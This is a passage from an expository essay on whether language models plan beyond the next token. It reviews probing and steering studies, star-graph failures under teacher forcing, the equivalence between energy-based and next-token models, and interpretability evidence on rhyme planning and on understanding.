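### Predicting answers the model might still reach

A single token can also change the final answer in a long response. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduces a way to find such tokens. At each point in a response, researchers substitute other likely tokens, let the model continue many times and record the final answers. In GPT-3.5, single tokens sometimes turned an uncertain outcome into a nearly certain one.

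*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether activations can predict these outcomes without generating the alternatives. In one example, a book sold for 27.50 makes a 10% profit, and the model must find the percentage profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The book cost 25, so the answer is a 3% profit. Llama 3.2 3B correctly worked out the cost but then wrote "Now, we can calculate the loss" and answered 3% loss. The word "loss" shifted the distribution of possible final answers sharply toward the wrong one.

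On ten questions, the researchers trained linear probes to predict this distribution from the activation at each token. The best probe had an error of 0.11, where 0 is perfect. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85. A probe trained on Gemma 2 2B's activations on the same text had an error of 0.19. Most of the information is therefore available from the text, but Llama's activations may contain additional information about what it will do.

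That difference is hard to interpret because Gemma 2 2B is a smaller model and may have represented the text less well. The test tokens also came from the same ten answers as the training tokens, and neighboring tokens often have similar outcomes. Even an accurate prediction of the final answer wouldn't show that the activations contain the reasoning that could lead to it.

Zur and colleagues also tried to steer the model toward particular answers. In the book example, steering toward "3% profit" often worked before the word "loss" but almost never after it. Across token positions, steering worked better where the model was already more likely to reach the desired answer (correlation 0.57). This suggests that several answers remain possible until the model commits to one. But once the model has written "loss", the word itself favors the wrong answer, so steering has to overcome the text as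 well as any internal commitment.

### Three explanations for a decoded alternative

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) gives three reasons why a decoder might recover an option that a model did not choose. The model may encode the situation, such as which points in a maze connect, without following the unchosen route. It may compute where that route leads. Or the decoder may compute the route itself from other information in the activations. More than one of these can be true.

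Sion tested Gemma 4 31B on graphs with two possible actions, each leading through several points to a reward. The model had to choose the better action with a single letter, and Sion used a probe to try to identify a point on the unchosen branch from the activation just before the answer. The original probe was right about both graphs in only 2.0% of matched pairs, compared with 19.5% for a predictor that used a few features of the text and the model's choice. But the probe also failed to read labels that the prompt stated outright, so its low score is weak evidence about the model.

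A later version succeeded on 69% of pairs, but there were only two candidate points at the relevant depth, one on each branch. A control that identified the chosen point and then picked the other was right 82% of the time, so the decoder could have found the unchosen point by elimination.

Sion then ruled this out with pairs of graphs. In each pair, the chosen branch stayed the same, but two points on the other branch swapped roles, so the one that had led to a reward became a dead end and the other led to the reward. The activations for the two candidate labels were identical in both graphs. A decoder that used only those activations and the model's choice could be right at most half the time.

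The new probe worked reasonably well on other questions. It identified a simple label among twelve candidates 88.6% of the time and the continuation of the chosen branch 75.6% of the time. For the unchosen branch, it scored 52.1%, indistinguishable from chance. Accuracy rose to 70.3% when the changed rules came before the candidate labels, so that the labels' own activations could reflect the change.

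This doesn't show that Gemma ignored the unchosen branch. To choose well, it probably needs to know the reward at the end of each branch, but it may not need the points in between once it has compared the rewards. The difference from the path-finding results may also be due to differences in the tasks and in the activations used. In Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' task, the unused path was as good as the one the model wrote, while in Sion's task the alternative was worse. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also used activations from the whole prompt, whereas Sion's probe used only the final activation and those for the candidate labels.

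### Changing the outcome of the unchosen option

Sion proposes changing the supposed representation of an alternative that a probe can decode, then checking whether the model's choice changes as predicted. This would test whether the model uses the alternative, but Sion did not run the test.

Such an experiment could use a prompt in which action A earns 5 and action B earns 3, so the model chooses A. Researchers would run a second prompt in which B earns 9, then copy only the part of the activation that seems to hold B's outcome into the first run. If the model computes both outcomes and compares them, it should now choose B. Copying an outcome of 4 instead should leave the choice unchanged, which would help rule out that copying merely disrupts the model. If the decoder had inferred the outcome from information the model does not use, copying either outcome should not affect the choice.

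The remaining possibility is that the model represents the rules of the graph and chooses without computing B's outcome separately. To test this, researchers could change the representation of a rule so that B should earn 9, while holding the supposed outcome representation at 3. If the model still chooses A, the rule probably affects the choice through the computed outcome. If the model switches to B, the rule can affect the choice by another route. If no patch to B's outcome had an effect, the model might still have computed that outcome without using it, or the researchers might have changed the wrong part of the activation.

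## Is generation only one step at a time?

Nobody disputes that an LLM outputs one token at a time. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, calls it "a machine that predicts the next token", which correctly describes its output. Two further claims are disputed. The first, the one-step account, is that the computation inside each pass also concerns only the next token. The second, related claim is that training on next tokens can't teach a model to look ahead.

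### Who holds the one-step account

*Taming AI Bots* (2023) comes close to stating the one-step account. It argues that a successfully pretrained model keeps all the information useful for predicting the next token and as little else as possible, so it "maintains no representation of the space of sentences". But if information about later words helps predict the next one, a model that keeps all useful information will keep that too.

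*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, presents the best-known related view. It describes an LLM as a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together word sequences from its training data without any reference to meaning. Bender still argues along these lines. Bender's *Media* page lists a March 2026 article with Alex Hanna whose Italian title means "Statistical imitation: why ChatGPT seems intelligent without really being so".

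Grzankowski and colleagues point out that the parrot claim, which is about meaning, differs from the claim that LLMs only predict the next word. A mechanism that predicts words could in principle be sensitive to meaning, and a real parrot mimics sounds without predicting anything.

Some writers accept that LLMs work by predicting the next token but don't regard this as a limit. Grzankowski and colleagues quote Murray Shanahan, who calls next-token prediction "an engineering fact" and finds it noteworthy that such prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems a model has never seen. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) also treats next-token prediction as the core idea, and argues that LLMs determine causal structure in text.

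Grzankowski and colleagues object that describing models as next-token predictors explains too little. If one model has learned to answer questions about baseball and another to give baking advice, both predict next tokens, so this fact can't explain why only the second can tell you how to whisk an egg. They compare the description to the "gene's eye view" in biology, which treats genes as the only units of natural selection and so leaves out how genes work together in an organism.

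Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that people confuse a training objective with a finished product. In one example, a model with access to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The gap is a good reason to judge whole systems, but it doesn't show what happens inside a forward pass, because the model in the larger system still predicts tokens as before.

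Engineers have a more practical complaint, that next-token models are short-sighted. *Residual Energy Based Models for Text Generation* blamed incoherence in long texts on choosing one token at a time "without lookahead". More recently, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues argue in *Thinking into the Future* (2026) that the training objective forces a model to commit to a single choice at every step and keeps it from exploring several continuations. But choosing a token fixes only the text, and the activations can still carry information about alternatives.

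### When training fails to teach lookahead

In pretraining, a model always receives the true earlier tokens as input, even where it would have chosen others. This is called teacher forcing. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained this way never learn to handle errors that build up as they generate text. Even a model with only a 1% chance of getting each token wrong has an 87% chance of making at least one mistake in 200 tokens.

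Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, consider this criticism too weak. It assumes that the model has learned to predict each token well. If so, a program that checks the output and backtracks might repair the mistakes. They argue that on some tasks teacher forcing prevents a model from learning to predict well.

Their example is a star-shaped graph, in which several separate arms lead from a central node. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the center and the end of one arm, and has to write the path between them. Suppose the connections are "9 4, 7 3, 3 12, 7 9" and the model has to get from 7 to 4. The answer is "7 9 4". To choose 9 over 3, the model has to find out which arm ends at 4. The easiest way is to start at 4 and work backwards.

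Once the 9 appears in the training text, however, the model can predict the 4 by finding the connection that begins with 9. On longer arms, this shortcut works for every node except the first after the center. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, predicting the later nodes no longer helps it learn to find the path. Only the first choice still requires the whole search, and the training signal for that choice does not reward a partly correct method. If the search has five steps and the model could perform each in ten ways, only one of the 100,000 combinations is right.

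The experiments matched this account. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and a recurrent network, Mamba, on 200,000 graphs until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did no better than choosing an arm at random, which gives 50% accuracy with two arms and 20% with five. When given a random first step, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Even small models learned the task when trained on reversed answers, which start at the goal, so the networks could represent a solution, though ordinary training did not lead them to it.

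Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same thing happens with stories. A novelist may have to decide on a character's past before writing the conflict that this past will later resolve. A model in training can often predict the resolution from the conflict and the past already on the page, so it may never learn to plan a resolution in advance. They did not test this on stories.

Later studies confirm the failure but suggest that it depends on the shortcut. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) report that ordinary next-token training does poorly on star graphs and that a different objective does much better. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) tested next-token training on tree-shaped graphs, where the shortcut fails because the previous node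 doesn't determine the next one. Models then began to learn planning, though training on several tokens at once still worked better. Frydenlund's *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* shows that models can learn even the star task with teacher forcing if researchers present it differently.

Next-token training therefore sometimes produces lookahead rather than one-step computation, but not reliably. Whether a model learns to look ahead depends partly on whether its training data contain an easier way to predict the same tokens. This fits Hanna and Ameisen's suggestion that models learn planning one task at a time.

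### A sum over continuations

A correct next-token probability depends on the rest of the text, however the model computes it. If $x$ is the text so far, $t$ is a possible next token and $y$ is a complete continuation, then

$$P(t \mid x) = \sum_{y\ \text{beginning with}\ t} P(y \mid x)$$

This follows from the rules of probability. Suppose a text reads "For lunch she ate" and continues with an article and a fruit. The fruit is "apple" with probability 0.3, "orange" with 0.1, "pear" with 0.4 and "banana" with 0.2. The probability of "an" is then 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, and that of "a" is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

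A system could produce these numbers by drawing a fruit at random, writing the article that fits and then writing the fruit. A lookup table with three rows could produce them too:

| Text so far | Stored probabilities for the next word |
|---|---|
| For lunch she ate | "an" 0.4, "a" 0.6 |
| For lunch she ate an | "apple" 0.75, "orange" 0.25 |
| For lunch she ate a | "pear" 0.67, "banana" 0.33 |

The table gives "an apple" a probability of 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, the same as before. No amount of output could distinguish the two systems, even though the first has chosen a fruit before it writes the article and the first row of the table contains nothing about fruit.

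An LLM can't work exactly like either system. It can't pick a fruit at random first, because the random draw comes only after the forward pass. If it had already chosen "apple", it would give "an" a probability close to 1. To arrive at 0.4 by looking ahead, it would have to weigh several fruits at once. It also can't store a complete lookup table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ possible texts of 20 tokens. An LLM has to compute its probabilities, but it could do so with a rule of thumb about which articles tend to follow "ate", without representing any fruit.

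### Models that score whole sequences

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, use this sum to connect LLMs with models that judge a response as a whole. An energy-based model gives each complete response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $R(x,y)$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{R(x,y')}}$$

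An energy-based model's sum covers every possible response, so the model takes later words into account by definition. The sum also requires an extremely large amount of computation. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares this with a next-token model, which computes a separate sum over the vocabulary for each token. For responses of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the next-token model's sums have 500,000 terms in total, while the energy-based model's single sum has about $10^{47}$.

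Blondel and colleagues prove that for every energy-based model there is a next-token model with exactly the same probabilities, and the reverse. The logit $q$ that the next-token model needs for token $t$ after text $s$ is

$$q(s,t) = r(s,t) + V(s,t), \qquad V(s,t) = \log \sum_j e^{q(st,\,j)}$$

Here $r$ is the token's own part of the overall score, $st$ is the text with $t$ added, and $V$ measures the total weight of everything that could follow. If $t$ ends the response, there is no $V$ term.

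In the fruit example, let $e^R$ be 3 for "an apple", 1 for "an orange", 4 for "a pear" and 2 for "a banana". The articles have no score of their own, so their logits consist entirely of the value of what comes later. The logit for "an" is log(3 + 1) = 1.39, and the logit for "a" is log(4 + 2) = 1.79. Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6.

Developers often use reinforcement learning that rewards whole responses while penalizing large departures from the original model. The ideal result of such training is an energy-based model, in which a reward for the choice of fruit also changes the probability of the article before it. If a reward doubled the weight of "an apple" from 3 to 6, the total weight would rise from 10 to 13 and the probability of "an" from 40% to 54%.

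Blondel and colleagues also show that the best possible next-token model and the best possible energy-based model fit any training data equally well. They conclude that Bachmann and Nagarajan's failures come from the difficulty of reaching the best solution, not from the objective. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that a next-token model can represent any distribution over sequences and question whether training finds the right one.

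We can infer little from the equivalence about what a trained network does, because the proof holds for any model, even an enormous lookup table. In a table for the fruit example, "an" has a probability of 0.4 because someone stored that number. The number still equals a sum over futures, though the table never computes that sum.

A real network also has a limited size and imperfect training. For such a network, Blondel and colleagues prove only that if its logits are close to the ideal ones, its distribution over responses is close too, with a bound that loosens as responses get longer. Their experiments used tiny artificial languages, for which they could compute the full sum. They point out that a next-token model has a harder function to learn, because it must learn the value of all possible futures from the past alone.

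### What would refute the one-step account

Since outputs and equivalence proofs can't settle the question, the evidence must come from inside the model. The one-step account is false for a model on a given task if the model has an internal state that represents something other than the next token and causally uses that state.

Decoding alone doesn't meet this standard. The finding that a GPT-J activation can predict two or three tokens ahead shows only that the information is decodable, but the 2025 survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* treats it as proof that transformers build plans.

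Several kinds of finding do meet the standard. Swapping binding identifiers swapped the model's answers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside a model changed the number of legs it gave, although neither animal was a candidate for the next token. Changing the board state represented inside an Othello model changed the moves it predicted, and erasing a language model's "remove tag" often made the model treat the removed object as still present.

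All these states concern the text so far or something the model worked out from it. Fewer results indicate that models also prepare later words, but some do. Changing the planned rhyme in Claude's couplets also changed the words before it. In the larger Qwen3 models, features for "accountant" influenced the choice of "an", the word just before it.

The rhyme could be decoded at the line break in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, but the decodable information had almost no effect on the output. The activations that predicted a story's animal also had almost no effect. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test whether their model uses its information about unused paths. These results do not confirm that generation is only one step at a time, because the models may use such information elsewhere.

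### "Everything serves the next token in the end"

One reply to the successful tests is that "spider" is in the activations only because it helps the model output "8". On this view, the states are just steps in next-token prediction.

The reply is true but uninformative. An activation in an LLM can affect the text only by changing the probability of some token when that token is next. If this is enough to make a state "about the next token", no experiment could provide evidence against the account. A chess program also outputs one move at a time, and everything it computes serves the choice of a move. This is true whether the program searches ten moves ahead or copies moves from a book of openings, so we can't use this fact to tell which kind of program we have.

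A stronger version of the reply is about why training produced these states. Wu and colleagues' myopic training results suggest that much of the information later positions use is there because it helped with an earlier prediction. But the reason training produced a state doesn't determine what the state represents. For example, a state can identify an animal even if training produced it only because it improved the prediction of "8".

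In some cases, an internal state affects later tokens but not the next one. When researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Claude's second line still began with "His hunger was", but the rest of the line changed. The sines that a small transformer stored for later positions are another example.

### "A plan recomputed at every token is not a plan"

The other reply is that a model might recompute the rhyme from the first line at every token. It would then make a series of separate predictions that happen to agree, without ever holding a plan.

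Researchers can test whether a model's later passes depend on states stored in earlier ones by changing an activation at one position and leaving the text alone. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the rhyming candidates "rabbit" and "habit" in Claude and added "green" at the line break, the final word changed. A model that worked out the rhyme only from the first line, which was still there, could have returned to "rabbit" or "habit". Claude's later passes therefore depended on a state from an earlier one. The objection that generation is only one step at a time is closer to the truth for Qwen3, where the search for a rhyme seems to start shortly before the line ends.

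Recomputation is also compatible with planning. In model-predictive control, a controller plans a sequence of actions, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the new situation. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite this method as an explicit form of forward-looking behavior. At every step, the expected later actions help determine the current one, which the one-step account rules out.

The objection is right that looking ahead differs from committing to a particular outcome. A system could weigh all four fruits to choose "an", discard the result, and then weigh "apple" against "orange" from scratch. It would have looked ahead without deciding on a fruit. Its output would have the same probabilities as if it had chosen "apple" from the start, so again only the internal states could distinguish the two cases.

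### Understanding, intention and consciousness

The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* describes a debate between Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI about whether chatbots really understand language. Evidence against the one-step account doesn't settle that question. Bender argues that a system trained only on the form of language can learn only patterns in form, and a "rabbit" state that organizes a line of verse might be such a pattern. But the findings make it hard to call the process haphazard, because in some lines the ending shapes the words that lead up to it.

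Lin distinguishes functional understanding, the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from the understanding people have through their bodies and experience. Swapping "France" for "China" and getting the right capital, language and continent is evidence of functional understanding. Lin thinks current models have a good deal of it in limited areas but lack the other kind, as well as unified beliefs and intentions.

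Intention also requires more than a representation of the future. Sion argues that some goal-directed behavior doesn't require the ability to represent possible outcomes, and that having this ability isn't enough to establish that a system has goals, beliefs and desires. A chess program that searches ten moves ahead compares many possible futures, but few people would say it wants to win.

The answer for consciousness depends even more on which theory one accepts. For Dehaene and colleagues, becoming conscious of something just means that it enters a global workspace, so evidence about how information spreads through a network bears directly on the question. They also look for self-monitoring, in which a system gathers information about its own states and uses it in reasoning. Someone who believes that consciousness requires a living body could accept the results of all these experiments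 and still conclude that Claude is not conscious.
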